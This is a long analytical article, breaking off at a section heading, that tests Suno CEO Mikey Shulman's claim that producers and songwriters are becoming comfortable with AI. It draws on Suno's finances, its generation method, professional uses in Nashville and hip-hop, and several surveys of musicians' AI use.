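# Suno's claim that the music industry is growing comfortable with AI

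## What did Suno's chief executive say, and what would make it true?

Suno is an American company that makes a generative music model, a program trained on recordings that produces new audio, often a whole song with vocals, from a text or audio prompt. In April 2026 its chief executive and co-founder, Mikey Shulman, told The Hollywood Reporter, an entertainment trade magazine, that a "market shift" was under way among people who make music for a living. He said he did not meet many producers and songwriters who weren't using Suno "at least a little bit in their workflows". He also said people were becoming "a little more comfortable being public and upfront about their use" and, most importantly to him, a bit more optimistic about the future, though he added that "it's not everyone".

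Black Enterprise's *Suno CEO Reveals How ‘Comfortable’ The Music Industry Is Becoming* has a headline that makes a broader claim than Shulman did in the interview it reports. Shulman used "comfortable" only to describe producers and songwriters being open about using Suno. The headline applies the word to the whole music industry and to AI-generated content in general. His statement could therefore be true even if the headline is false.

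Shulman also told the magazine that the change "wasn't even happening at the end of last year" and had come in the first months of 2026. giacomo.mov (2026) quotes that line in *AI Music's Tipping Point Has Arrived in 2026*, on the blog of OneMoreShot.ai, a company that sells AI music videos.

### The company

Shulman founded Suno in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2022, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. His co-founders were Georg Kucsko, Martin Camacho and Keenan Freyberg, whom he knew from Kensho, a company that builds AI for financial data. The song generator first ran as a bot on the chat service Discord in about September 2023. A basic web version followed around Thanksgiving and had 90% of the traffic within five days, according to TBPN Digest's *Suno CEO* (2025), an automated summary of an interview Shulman gave to the technology talk show TBPN.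 The full public launch came that December.

Anyone can make a limited number of songs on Suno for free. Palazzolo reports in *Music App Suno Nearly Quadruples Annual Recurring Revenue to $150 Million* that paid plans, which allow more songs, cost $10 or $30 a month. In the November 2025 TBPN interview, Shulman said professional content creators made up a mid-single-digit percentage of users. He said the rest were mostly people who love music but had never made any, and that they brought in about as much money per person as the heaviest users.

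Suno usually reports its income as annual recurring revenue, which is current subscription income projected over a full year. According to The Statesman, this was $50 million at the start of 2025 and $140 million by 30 September. In late February 2026 the company announced that it had reached $300 million and two million paying subscribers, as Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming* reported. Investors valued Suno at $2.45 billion in November 2025, when it raised $250 million, and at $5.4 billion on 3 June 2026, when it raised another $400 million. SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI music startup Suno AI raises over $400M* (2026) named Bond Capital as the leader of the June round. In July, Lazarus (2026) reported in Fortune that Suno had over 100 million lifetime users, but still gave the February numbers for subscribers and revenue.

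Dividing $300 million by two million subscribers gives an average of $150 a year each, or $12.50 a month, not far above the $10 price of the cheaper plan. If everybody paid the full monthly price, seven subscribers in eight would be on the $10 plan and one in eight on the $30 plan (discounts would raise the second share). These are the finances of a mass-market hobby product, and Shulman told TBPN in March 2026 that Suno was "a consumer entertainment company, not an AI lab", according to TBPN Digest's *Suno CEO Mikey Shulman* (2026). Suno's growth is therefore very weak evidence about songwriters. Professionals are a few per cent of users, so Suno could double its subscriber count without winning over any more of them. It could also win over nearly all of them without much visible effect on revenue.

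### What Shulman had said before

A remark in January 2025 had hurt his reputation among musicians. On the podcast The Twenty Minute VC, he said that most people "don't enjoy the majority of the time they spend making music". He argued that the long practice needed to get good at an instrument or production software keeps most people out. In the same interview, according to Complete Music Update's *Suno CEO Mikey Shulman says making music sucks, skill doesn’t matter* (2025), he predicted that taste would come to matter more in art and skill a lot less.

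Shulman's remarks drew a quick backlash, and he soon admitted that he had "expressed his thoughts badly", Mixmag's *CEO of AI music app Suno criticised* reported. A year later he told the Associated Press, "Clearly, I wish I had said different words," in a story that WBUR carried in February 2026 as *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry*. He explained that perfecting a piece of music takes many repetitions and that not all of those minutes are enjoyable. He also said that he had played bass in rock bands at school and college and still played music every day for fun. "I really wish I had chosen different words," he said in an interview Billboard published in March, which Music In Africa's *Suno CEO revises comments on music creation, outlines AI platform plans* quoted. He took back his wording, but he did not change his position on what most angered record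 companies, the training of Suno's model on copyrighted songs without permission. RouteNote's *Maybe making music is “enjoyable” after all* noted that he regards this training as fair use, the US copyright doctrine that permits some copying without permission.

He had made claims about professionals' use of Suno before the April interview. In January 2025 he said on the podcast that the majority of artists he talked to "use and love Suno" and that only a couple were "not so into it", though he conceded that this was a "biased sample". In November 2025 he spoke instead of producers and songwriters, and said that virtually every one he came across was using Suno, at least for ideas and drafts. He repeated a comparison he had heard from someone in the business, that Suno was the industry's Ozempic, after the weight-loss drug: "everybody's on it, nobody wants to talk about it".

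These statements do not quite agree about timing. In November Shulman described a sharp rise in professional use over the previous six months, from about the middle of 2025. In April he said that the shift had not begun by the end of that year. The statements can both be right if professionals took up the tool during 2025 and started to talk about it in 2026. If so, the April statement contains no news about use, only about openness and optimism. Even the openness was recent or slight. Only weeks earlier, the TBPN summary of 26 March still described professional artists as using Suno widely but quietly, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that hitmakers were hiding their use of music generators.

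### His interest and his sample

Shulman gains if people believe that everybody in the studio already uses Suno, because that belief helps the company with investors, labels that have yet to settle, and hesitant songwriters. Suno closed its $400 million round in June, two months after the interview. It was also defending itself in court against Universal Music Group and Sony Music, two of the three largest record companies, having settled with the third, Warner Music Group, in November 2025. Some music industry professionals now share Shulman's interest because they invested in the June round, according to Bowden (2026), in *AI Music Creator Suno Raises $400M Series D at $5.4B Valuation*.

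He could still be right. He can see who has Suno accounts and how they use them, which outsiders cannot, and people with less to gain have reported similar things. Black Enterprise reported that Autumn Rowe, a songwriter who has worked with Dua Lipa and Jon Batiste, has seen peers use Suno to make demos (rough recordings used to present a song to an artist, label or publisher) that artists later took up.

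The sample is the weaker point, because "I don't meet a lot of producers and songwriters who aren't using Suno" describes only the people Shulman meets, and he meets many of them because of Suno. Billboard, which interviewed him in the week of the 2026 Grammy Awards, described songwriting camps that the company had been running and a private VIP programme. If, for illustration, three in ten songwriters used Suno and users were ten times as likely as non-users to meet him, about four in five of the songwriters he met would be users, even though most songwriters were not. His phrase "at least a little bit" would also cover a producer who tried Suno once and discarded the result.

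### Who "the music industry" is

Producers and songwriters are two of the many trades involved in bringing a song to listeners. Songwriters write the words and music. A publisher manages their songs and finds uses for them, and a collecting society licenses compositions for many writers at once and pays them royalties. Performers sing and play. A producer directs the recording and, in pop and hip-hop, often also builds the instrumental track. A record company, or label, pays for the recording and markets it. The major labels are Universal, Sony and Warner. A distributor delivers the finished tracks to streaming services such as Spotify, which pay for the right to play them. Many independent musicians do several of these jobs themselves.

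A recorded song involves two copyrights. Writers and publishers usually hold the copyright in the composition, which is the words and music. A label usually holds the copyright in the recording, which is one particular performance of that composition. A singer who records a new version of an old song needs rights to the composition but not to the old recording. A company that trains a model on a commercial audio file copies both. A label can therefore license its recordings to an AI company without the songwriters' agreement.

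This is why "the industry" rarely has one attitude to AI. In September 2026 Suno released its v6 models in partnership with Warner, the music company BMG and the distributor Believe (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music*, 2026). Universal and Sony were still suing Suno at the time. Interests also differ among the people who make recordings. A songwriter who can produce a convincing demo alone no longer has to pay a session singer, who loses the fee.

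### Four senses of "comfortable"

Shulman's statement contains four testable claims: producers and songwriters use Suno, they are more open about it, they are more optimistic, and something changed after late 2025. The headline version also involves the contracts between AI companies and rights holders. Four meanings of "comfortable" are worth separating, because a person or company can be comfortable in one sense but not the others.

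| Sense | Meaning | Place in the April statement | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Working with the tools | Few producers and songwriters he meets do without Suno | Surveys that do not recruit people for their views on AI |
| Openness | Admitting it | People are "a little more comfortable" saying so | Credits, labels on tracks, interviews under a real name |
| Licensing | Signing contracts with the tools' makers | Absent | Signed deals, and which of the two copyrights they cover |
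| Approval | Thinking the tools good for music | People are "a bit more optimistic" | Polls, open letters and the positions of unions |

Rowe uses Suno openly, but her approval is partial at best. She has experimented with remixing older, unreleased songs of her own, and she says so under her own name. She thinks Suno could give writers more leverage if they can do more of the production themselves, but she worries about younger writers who turn to it before they have spent many hours learning to craft songs. The songwriters in the Ozempic comparison use AI without admitting it. Licensing can go ahead without use, openness or approval from songwriters, because a label's lawyers can sign for a catalogue even if no songwriter ever opens the program. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026) reported that Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive,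 presented the Suno deal as the start of a growing new revenue stream for artists and songwriters. That commercial judgement may well be sound, but it is not evidence of what Warner's artists think.

In December 2026, Ang (2026) wrote in *The music industry is slowly making peace with AI* that this peace depends on fair payment. Lofai Lo, Warner's president for the Asia-Pacific region, told a Fortune conference in Macau that respect for the value of music should show in "the economics, the deal-making and any operational details". This is again comfort in the licensing sense.

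"AI" needs to be read as carefully as "comfortable". Venable's *From Disruption to Infrastructure* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that speakers at a summit at Berklee College of Music in Boston agreed that AI music is a growing set of uses rather than a single thing. A producer who uses software to split an old recording into stems (separate layers such as the vocal or the drums) is using AI, but that isn't evidence about Suno. An AI-assisted track, which combines human writing or performance with generated parts, may also be received differently from a fully AI-generated one, in which the model produced all the audio. Approving of AI also doesn't mean approving of every company that sells it. WBUR reported that in February 2026 the singer-songwriter Tift Merritt and six others wrote a letter saying that many in their community were "embracing responsible AI as a tool for creation",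 but telling artists to avoid Suno.

The claim about optimism is the hardest to define because Shulman did not say what people had become optimistic about. A producer can expect to do well out of AI and still think it is bad for music. Approval is the closest thing anyone can measure, and asking people about it would be more reliable than using one chief executive's impression of the mood. Five months after Shulman described that mood, Infobae's *Tengo una visión del futuro* (2026) reported that he was defending the Warner agreement amid lawsuits from other labels and criticism from several artists.

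The claim of a change since late 2025 needs the most evidence. A single survey from 2026 cannot confirm it, however high its numbers. Confirming it would require asking comparable groups of producers and songwriters the same question before and after the turn of the year, and finding that a larger share used the tools, admitted using them or approved of them the second time.

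## How does Suno make a song, and what do professionals do with it?

Shulman's phrase "at least a little bit in their workflows" covers very different jobs. A country songwriter may want a cheap demo, a hip-hop producer an old-sounding recording to cut up, and a pop writer a way to revive an unreleased song. These uses leave different amounts of generated sound in the finished record and cause different people to lose paid work. Accounts of these jobs are evidence about how professionals use Suno, and those that musicians give under their own names are also evidence about how openly they use it.

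### From prompt to sound

Digital audio is a list of numbers that record the height of a sound wave at successive moments. In Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, a podcast interview from before the release of v6, Shulman said Suno works with 48,000 of these numbers a second. At that rate, a three-minute song has 8.64 million numbers for each stereo channel. The founders first calculated that good music would need models and computing power a couple of orders of magnitude beyond what existed. Shulman said they changed their minds when they found a way to compress audio very efficiently.

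Suno has not published the design of its current models. Jack Brody, its chief product officer, declined to give specifics about how v6 works, according to Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models*. But the general method is known from EnCodec, an audio compressor that Meta researchers released in 2022, and Bark, an open model that Suno built on EnCodec in 2023.

*High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) describes EnCodec, which has three parts that were trained together. For audio with 24,000 numbers a second, an encoder turns each stretch of 320 numbers, about 13 thousandths of a second, into a much shorter description called a frame, which makes 75 frames a second. A quantizer then replaces each frame with entries from codebooks, which are fixed lists of 1,024 entries. An entry's position in its list is called a token. A decoder turns the chosen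 entries back into sound. During training, the researchers compared the output with the original recording. They also used other networks to tell the two apart, so that EnCodec learned to reduce the differences those networks detected.

One list of 1,024 entries is far too coarse to describe a frame well, so EnCodec uses several lists, called codebooks, in turn. The first supplies the nearest match to the frame, the second supplies the nearest match to the remaining error, and so on. The number 7.38 can be stored in the same way. Taking 7 from a list of whole numbers leaves 0.38, and taking 0.4 from a list of tenths leaves −0.02, which is in a list of hundredths. Adding the three entries gives 7.38 again. Eight codebooks contain 8,192 entries in all and use 80 bits for each frame, the same number of bits as in an example in *SoundStream* (2021), the paper on EnCodec's forerunner. A single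 list offering as many choices would need 2 to the power of 80 entries, more than a trillion trillion.

*Stack-and-Delay* (2023), a paper on faster music generation, gives the number of tokens in a song as frames per second × codebooks × duration in seconds. With 75 frames a second and 8 codebooks, EnCodec produces 600 tokens a second, so a three-minute song takes 108,000 tokens. That is one-fortieth of the 4.32 million numbers in the same song at 24,000 a second. EnCodec's 48,000-a-second version produces 150 frames a second, so eight codebooks would double the total to 216,000 tokens. These figures illustrate the method and are not Suno's.

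Another model learns to write such sequences. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the song ends. This is called autoregression, and chatbots generate text the same way. Because the draw is random, one prompt can produce many different songs. MusicGen, the open model in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023), accepts a melody as well as text, which suits songwriters who start from something they have hummed or strummed.

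According to Suno's *Model Card* (2023), Bark divides the prediction among three small models. The first turns text into "semantic tokens", a rough plan of the sound. The second turns that plan into tokens from EnCodec's first two codebooks, and the third fills in the other six. For a three-minute song, the second model would have to generate 27,000 tokens one at a time, and the third would fill in the remaining 81,000 without going one by one. But Suno (2023) told users that Bark works well only for about 13 seconds. It is mainly a speech model, though it will sing if the user puts musical notes around the words, and Suno offered its music models separately. Bark therefore shows that Suno's engineers had mastered the token method by April 2023, but not that they still use it.

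Shulman has confirmed one part of this account, telling Sequoia that Suno chose autoregression over diffusion. A diffusion model starts from noise and refines a whole clip over many passes. At the time, most music generators made clips of 10 or 12 seconds that sounded good. Suno wanted whole songs, with words and a story, and accepted worse sound to get them. Shulman admitted that for a long time anybody could identify a Suno song within a second because it "sounds like crap". Before Suno's Discord bot opened, its model also made only 12.5-second clips, and it did not always sing the words requested. At EnCodec's rate, a clip that long would be 7,500 tokens, about a fourteenth of a full song.

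He did not say whether Suno's compressed audio consists of discrete tokens, and an autoregressive model can also predict continuous values, so the token account is a good guess about Suno, not a documented fact. He did say that Suno builds no music theory into its models, not even the twelve notes of the Western scale, and no distinction between voices and instruments. The model produces one mixed sound. If the user supplies no lyrics, separate language models write them and expand a short style description into fuller cues.

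Suno also learns from its users' taste. It makes two versions of every song and learns from signals about which one the user preferred, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026). Shulman told Sequoia that these preferences matter more than model size, because music has no right answers to score a model against, and that Suno's models are "pretty small". Most of the preferences presumably come from hobbyists, since professionals are only a few per cent of users, and the two groups want different things. Brody told Engadget that musicians and producers often want "a brainstorming partner" rather than the single best result.

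### The controls that matter in a studio

Shulman (2026) announced Suno's three current models in *Introducing v6* on 9 September 2026. Suno trained them partly on licensed data. Paying subscribers get the main model, v6, which is meant to give precise and polished results, and v6-wild, which is less predictable and is Suno's response to the request for a brainstorming partner. A faster model, v6-mini, is open to everyone. Each model can make up to eight minutes of music at a time, according to Suno's *What's new in v6?*. Suno retired all its older models, so a writer who started a song on one of them can develop it further only with v6, according to Suno's *v6 FAQ*.

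For a songwriter, the most useful control is uploaded audio. A writer can record a song on a phone with one guitar, upload it and ask for a full arrangement in a chosen style, so Suno builds on an existing song instead of inventing one. People can also upload music that isn't theirs. In June 2025 Michigan Public's *Timbaland's AI music project is a ghost in a misguided machine* (2025) described the attention that followed a TikTok video in which the producer Timbaland fed Suno a beat by another musician, K Fresh Music. Shulman wrote in September 2026 that Suno now screens uploaded audio and lyrics for unauthorised use. Brody said in Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) that it also blocks prompts that directly ask for the likeness of a known artist or song.

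With section editing in v6, a user can replace a single word, or ask for a gospel choir in the chorus, and keep the rest of the song. Generating the song again to change one line would change everything else too, because each generation is a random draw. Another new command finds a riff at a given point in a song, isolates the guitar and builds a beat around it. With version 5.5 in March 2026, Suno (2026) introduced Voices, which puts the user's singing voice into generated songs, and Custom Models, which adapts Suno's model to the user's own tracks.

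Producers usually work in a digital audio workstation, a program for recording, arranging and mixing the parts of a song. Suno (2025) launched its own, Suno Studio, on 25 September 2025. It runs in a web browser and comes only with Premier, the more expensive of the two paid plans. A user can generate a single part, such as a bass line, to go with existing audio, or split a finished mix into stems (its separate parts) and export them to other software. Version 2.0, released in the summer of 2026, added effects, a synthesizer and support for MIDI, a format that stores notes instead of sound. With MIDI, a producer can correct one wrong note or give the whole part to another instrument without regenerating it.

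Studio still has gaps that matter to professionals. It does not run standard VST and Audio Units plug-ins, and it cannot synchronise directly with another workstation. Suno warned users of version 2.0 that some newly generated parts fall slightly ahead of or behind the beat, and advised them to check with a metronome. Suno's *Improvements to Studio* (2026), from 8 October, announced better detection of the first beat of the bar, so that unaccompanied vocals and similar clips need less alignment by hand. A producer who has worked for years with plug-ins in another program has good reason to use Suno for raw material and finish the record elsewhere.

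### Demos in Nashville

Many country stars record songs that other people wrote. The writers make a demo, and a publisher passes it to labels and managers, who may play it for the artist. Because an artist may hear dozens of songs, a demo with a full band has an advantage over one with just a voice and a guitar.

Digitpatrox's *The future of country music is here, and it's AI*, a repost of Charlie Harding's December 2025 feature for The Verge, describes one such session in detail. Patrick Irwin, Sam Fink and Duane Deerweater had written a song and recorded it as a voice memo with guitar and vocals. One of them uploaded the memo to Suno and typed "traditional country, male vocal, folk country, story telling, 90s country, rhythmic". Thirty seconds later they had two demos with drums, electric guitars, bass and backing harmonies. Irwin was equally astonished and disturbed.

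Songwriters used to pay a "track guy", a producer who builds demos alone, $500 to $1,000 for a demo. Maggie Reaves, a songwriter with a publishing deal, writes about 200 songs a year and used to save up for demos at $500 each. She now pays Suno $96 a year for a plan that doesn't include Studio, which she doesn't need for pitch demos. When she had one day to write for a major artist, she "threw it in Suno" and her publisher sent the result on. Demos of all 200 songs would once have cost $100,000, more than she could afford. Suno therefore replaced the demos she could afford and added many that nobody would have paid for, so musicians lost much less money than the number of AI demos would suggest.

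The writers in Harding's feature still write the words and the melody, because they find Suno's lyrics full of clichés. Harding compared Suno's sound to an old, over-compressed MP3 and heard a grainy, overcorrected quality in the voices. *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a research benchmark for detecting AI music, still lists two faults in generated singing: sounds that only resemble words and words that are almost right. These flaws matter less in a demo, which only has to convey the song. Reaves judged 70% of the output good enough to play in a car, where traffic noise hides the flaws. Country also suits the model. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that Suno is very good at country and pop, possibly because they are more formulaic than some other genres.

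The country singer Joe Nichols released "Say La V" on 17 July 2026. Brett Warren, Jason Sellers and Lance Miller wrote the song without AI, then used Suno to make a demo for Nichols and other singers. Nichols sent it back as "Too pop!" but kept humming the melody and eventually recorded a more country version, according to Saving Country Music's *Joe Nichols Reveals How Nashville Is Using New AI Tools*. The site thought his version still sounded pretty pop, so the demo may have shaped the record even though Nichols recorded the song himself. He sometimes puts his own songs into Suno to hear how others might understand them, as gospel or as bluegrass, but he says, "I don't want it building anything for me."

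A record made this way is hard to recognise as a product of AI. Most music generators use a type of decoder that leaves regular peaks in the sound's frequencies, and *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) traces those peaks to the network's design rather than the music it learned from. When a singer and band record the song from scratch, the new recording doesn't contain those peaks. The public knows about Suno's part in "Say La V" only because Nichols talked about it.

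The musicians who lose work are those who made demos for a living: track guys, studio owners, demo singers and the players who backed them. Ian Fitchuk, who produced Kacey Musgraves' *Golden Hour*, told Harding that some musicians used to earn six figures "only playing demo scale", the union rate for demos. Lauren Christy, who has written for Avril Lavigne and Britney Spears, described a singer's reaction to an AI-generated demo: "I hate this robot. She's singing it better than I am." The Decoder's *Insiders liken AI to "the Ozempic of the music industry"*, a summary of Rolling Stone's reporting, also quotes Christy on a star who texted her asking for songs. Christy fed lyrics and chords into an AI tool and sent back a demo almost at once, and the star wanted to record it.

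Suno is only one cause of this decline. Kenny Greenberg, a guitarist who has worked in Nashville since the 1970s, told the music commentator Bob Lefsetz in January 2026 that publishers used to give out deals readily and pay for a band and demos. They no longer did, he said, so many writers were turning to Suno (Lefsetz, 2026, *Suno Demos*). The songwriter Trannie Anderson, who doesn't use Suno, calls it "the final nail in the coffin" for the demo studios, which implies that they were already in trouble. For a writer whose publisher had stopped paying for demos, the alternative to Suno may have been a bare voice memo.

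Co-writers and producers can lose out too. Michelle Lewis, who has written for Cher and co-founded the group Songwriters of North America, said that songwriters privately call AI "kind of awesome" because they can write alone, keep the whole copyright and do without a producer. This is some evidence that songwriters approve of AI as well as use it, though saying so privately suggests they are not open about it. Demos may even imitate the voice of the artist they are pitched to. Dustin Lynch's manager confirmed to Harding that the singer had received such pitches. When WNXP, a Nashville radio station, looked into the practice, nobody would discuss it on the record.

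### Samples for hip-hop

A sample is a piece of an existing recording that a producer reuses in a new one. Hip-hop producers have long taken samples from soul records of the 1960s and 1970s. To release the new song legally, they normally need permission from the owners of both the recording and the composition, who may refuse or ask for a fee, a share of the new song, or both. A producer who can't get permission can hire studio musicians to play something similar.

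A music generator offers a substitute for either. The producer asks for, say, a 1970s soul ballad with strings, generates versions until one has a few good seconds, and splits off the stem that contains them. The producer then cuts up the fragment, changes its speed or pitch and adds drums, and a rapper writes and performs the verses, much as before. Young Guru, Jay-Z's longtime sound engineer, told Rolling Stone that he thought "more than half" of sample-based hip-hop was now made this way. His figure is a guess, but he is well placed to make one and has no product to sell. Producers also have a clear incentive to work this way. The music publisher Eric Olson said in the feature that Digitpatrox reposted that he likes generated samples because they need no clearance and nobody else has used them.

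The owners of old soul records and songs lose licence fees here, and so do the session players who would have recorded a new imitation. Unlike in Nashville, much of the loss falls on catalogues, so a retired soul singer who was never available for the new work may still lose royalties. A hip-hop track with such a sample also contains generated audio that a detector could find, whereas "Say La V" does not.

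AI-generated samples sometimes still need clearance. In 2024 a comedian made "BBL Drizzy", an AI-generated joke song about the rapper Drake, and the producer Metro Boomin remixed it. Drake then sampled it on "U My Everything", becoming the first artist to clear a sample from an AI-generated track, Fortune (2024) reported. He was using a song somebody else had made, whereas a producer who generates a private sample has nobody to ask for permission. But copyright offices have mostly ruled against protection for AI output, The Decoder noted, and if the sample has no copyright, another producer may be free to copy it.

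### Old songs

Autumn Rowe starts with finished songs of her own that were never released. Professional songwriters build up large stocks of songs that no artist recorded, and an old demo can make a good one sound ten years out of date. A writer can upload the demo to Suno, request a new style and hear the same tune as, say, a dance track or a slow ballad. Suno says a setting called Max Mode, which costs more, helps keep the new version close to the original. Having already written the song, the writer chooses the style, judges the results and finds an artist to record it.

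Publishers in Nashville run back catalogues through Suno in bulk to find new angles on forgotten songs, Harding reported. The producer Jacob Durrett uses it on unfinished ideas. He puts in a rough guitar track and gets back melodies and complete songs in any genre. He could try out the styles himself, but more slowly, and he calls the result "a productivity boost more than a creative boost".

A producer who might have made the new arrangement loses a fee, but few people would have paid for one when the song had already failed to find a singer. This use probably displaces the least work of any described here, and it can create some. Interspace Music's *Suno AI Helps Songwriter Turn 30-Year-Old Lyrics into Finished Tracks* describes a writer who made Suno demos from the lyrics, though it is a company blog post and so should be treated with caution. The writer then looked for professionals through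 Nashville demo studios and two online marketplaces, AirGigs and SoundBetter. The producer Vito Astone recreated all the instrumental parts of one song, a job he might not have had without the generated demo.

### The Grammy Week camp

A songwriting camp brings writers, producers and musicians together for a few days to write as many songs as they can. Suno ran one in Hollywood during Grammy Week, at the end of January and start of February 2026. The Grammy-winning producer Om'Mas Keith led it. Black Enterprise reported that writers generated fully produced tracks from simple prompts within minutes and that live instruments came afterwards, for a human touch. Writers usually write a song and then find a sound for it, but here they began with a complete sound and replaced or added to parts of it.

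People still chose the prompts, picked the best of many results and played the live parts. But the process eliminated the first stage of production, in which a producer and perhaps a rhythm section spend hours building a track for the writers to sing over. Musicians who add a part at the end still have work, but less of it. Shulman said the process shows AI enhancing talented musicians' creativity, not replacing it, but his company's *Introduction to Studio* promises users generated stems that fit their songs, "eliminating the need for sample libraries or additional musicians".

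Suno ran the camp as a demonstration of its own product. It invited people to watch, including Kristin Robinson of Billboard, and Shulman said the company was there "to listen a lot and learn and also show". The guests were established professionals. Timbaland and the songwriter Gino the Ghost have also taken part in Suno's camps, according to *Suno Launches ‘Spark,’ New Incubator Program for Independent Artists*. On his SoundBetter profile, *Gino The Ghost*, he lists a Grammy and work with Saweetie and Christina Aguilera, and offers to write a full song or just a hook. SoundBetter is one of the marketplaces where Astone's client looked for musicians. A fast generator could help a writer who sells hooks by the job, but he could lose a lot of work if his clients get one. His presence shows only that he was willing to try Suno. By September Suno was holding writing camps every week, which adds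 to the bias in Shulman's sample.

### Rowe's worry and Shulman's reply

Rowe worries about younger writers who turn to Suno before they have learned their craft. Shulman, also quoted in Black Enterprise, said an hour at the camp makes it "very apparent" that the best creatives make better things with these tools than "us mere mortals do".

He is probably right about that. Durrett can tell a good arrangement from a poor one because he has made both, and Nichols knew what to change in a demo that was too pop. That view is also better than Shulman's January 2025 prediction that skill would matter much less. But it does not answer Rowe's question about how the next group will learn their craft, because the people at the camp learned theirs before Suno existed. If skilled writers get the best results from Suno, her worry becomes more serious, since a beginner who skips the practice will also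 be worse at using the tool.

The same problem affects more than writers. Harding described Nashville's demo players as a "farm team", where future session musicians and producers get their experience, and warned of a talent shortage later if it disappears. People there call Nashville a "10-year town" because a hit usually takes about that long. Professionals in the city mostly started using Suno in 2025, so the first writers to learn the trade with it from the start have been doing so for at most two years.

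## How many professionals use AI, and do they admit it?

Surveys can reach musicians whom Shulman never meets. In several surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of music makers who said they use AI ranged from 32% to 87%. The range is wide mainly because the sponsors invited different people and counted different things as AI.

The figure of seven in ten, which The Decoder and others have repeated, comes from a survey of 1,194 people. Sonarworks, a company that sells correction software for speakers and headphones, commissioned the recording magazine Sound On Sound to run it. Owsinski's *Now We Know How Much Musicians Are Using AI Music Tech* reports that about 21% used AI regularly and almost 49% were still experimenting. Fewer than 20% had no interest in it.

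In *AI & Music Tech In 2026*, Sound On Sound's own account of the survey, Inglis calls the results representative because over 70% of the respondents were working professionals with more than ten years' experience. Their experience makes their answers relevant, but they may still not be typical of professionals. The *Sonarworks & SOS AI Survey* was open to anyone willing to spend five to eight minutes answering questions about AI for a chance to win headphones. Apart from the prize, people with no opinion on AI had little reason to reply. Sonarworks also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells an AI vocalist called VoiceAI. Only 13.7% of the respondents, about 164 people, were songwriters, so the survey covers people who record and mix songs much better than those who write them.

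Respondents used AI most for audio restoration (58%), which removes noise and repairs damaged sound. The figures were 38% for mixing assistants, 33.9% for mastering services (which do the final polish of a finished mix), and 20.9% for composition tools. Only composition tools resemble Suno, so the survey is good evidence that AI is common in studios but much weaker evidence that generative music models are.

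### Who asked, and whom

The highest figure, 87%, comes from LANDR's *How Musicians Really Use AI* (2025). LANDR sells AI mastering and surveyed 1,241 people from its own community, from beginners to experts, between 30 September and 6 October 2025. It counted AI anywhere in an artist's workflow, including promotion, so a singer who used AI only for cover art could be among the 87%. Only 29% used song generators, mostly for parts such as vocals and instruments. *Dream machine* (2026), a paper on the creative economy, appears to misattribute LANDR's 87% to the Sonarworks respondents.

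Moises and Water & Music's *Tools, Not Tricks* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,525 musicians from November and December 2025. Moises makes an app that mainly separates stems, and about 80% of the sample came from its users and followers. Two-thirds answered yes to "Have you used AI for music-related work in the last 12 months?", including 78% of professionals and 60% of hobbyists. The survey counted anyone who earned some income from music and did not identify as a hobbyist as a professional, which would include a guitarist with a few paid gigs a year. Among the AI users, 71% had separated stems and 24% had generated a full song from a text prompt.

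Tracklib has the opposite commercial interest, because it licenses human-made recordings for sampling and so competes with AI-generated samples. For *Music Producers & AI 2025* (2025), it surveyed 1,734 of its social media followers in October 2025 and found that 32% used AI to make music. Tracklib wrote in its press release, *Global study reveals music producers are rejecting AI* (2025), that 6% of producers used tools that make whole songs. In the report's chart, that 6% seems to be a share of AI users only, which would be about 2% of all respondents, or some 33 people.

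*Real musicians on AI in music* is Muse Group's survey of 1,200 users of its products, which include the sheet-music program MuseScore and the audio editor Audacity. It dates from March 2026, the month before Shulman's interview. Muse Group's *Do Musicians Really Hate AI?* reports that 70% were already using AI tools but 82% didn't want AI to generate their music. The 82% is everyone except the 18% who were open to generating music from scratch, with guidance and full control over editing, so it includes the 21% who would accept suggestions from AI.

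The Finnish collecting society Teosto had less reason to want a high or low rate of use, and it didn't draw its respondents from a software company's customers. It emailed its questionnaire to all its members and also distributed it through partner organisations and social media. In Teosto's *AI in the music industry 2025* (2025), 35% of 1,108 respondents had used AI to create music, which included both composing and mixing, and 6% had created a complete song with it. Among the AI users, 80% said they used it "very little" or "fairly little". But the survey ended in January 2025, before most of the uptake that Shulman described, and music was the main source of income for only 176 respondents.

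MIDiA Research, a London market research company, covers the broadest group, and its *Music creator survey* had 2,109 respondents worldwide in 2025. Hill, in *The wild west of AI gives way to structure and strategy*, reports MIDiA data from the third quarter of that year showing that 45% of music creators used no AI tools and that most of the use was technical. Mulligan (2026), in *Why the music industry needs to learn to live with AI*, put the share of all music creators who used generative AI in 2025 at 10%. Many of these creators are amateurs.

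| Survey | When | Respondents | Any AI use | Use of generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teosto | December 2024 to January 2025 | 1,108, mostly members of a collecting society | 35% in making music | 6% made a complete song |
| Mulligan and Hill, on MIDiA data | 2025 | Music creators, including amateurs | 55% | 10% used generative AI |
| LANDR | September to October 2025 | 1,241 from its own community | 87%, including promotion | 29% at any stage |
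| *Music Producers & AI 2025* | October 2025 | 1,734 of Tracklib's followers | 32% | About 2% made full songs |
| Moises and Water & Music | November to December 2025 | 1,525, mostly users of Moises | 67% | 16% made a full song from a prompt |
| Sonarworks | Published February 2026 | 1,194 volunteers | 70% | 21% used composition tools |
| Muse Group | March 2026 | 1,200 users of its products | 70% | Attitudes only: 18% open to it |

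The last column shows percentages of all respondents, not just AI users. None is above 29%, even among LANDR's customers, so Shulman's acquaintances are very unlike the musicians in these surveys. He could still be right about the writers and producers who work for major-label artists in Nashville and Los Angeles. They would be a tiny part of any of these samples, and nobody has published a survey of them alone.

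It isn't clear whether professionals use AI more than amateurs. They did in the Moises survey. In Finland, among people who didn't yet use AI, 80% of those who lived mainly from music said they would rather not or definitely not use it, against 74% of those for whom music was a second income. The surveys sampled different groups, since the Moises respondents had already chosen to use an AI app, while Teosto members in Finland had only registered a song.

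### Approval depends on the answers offered

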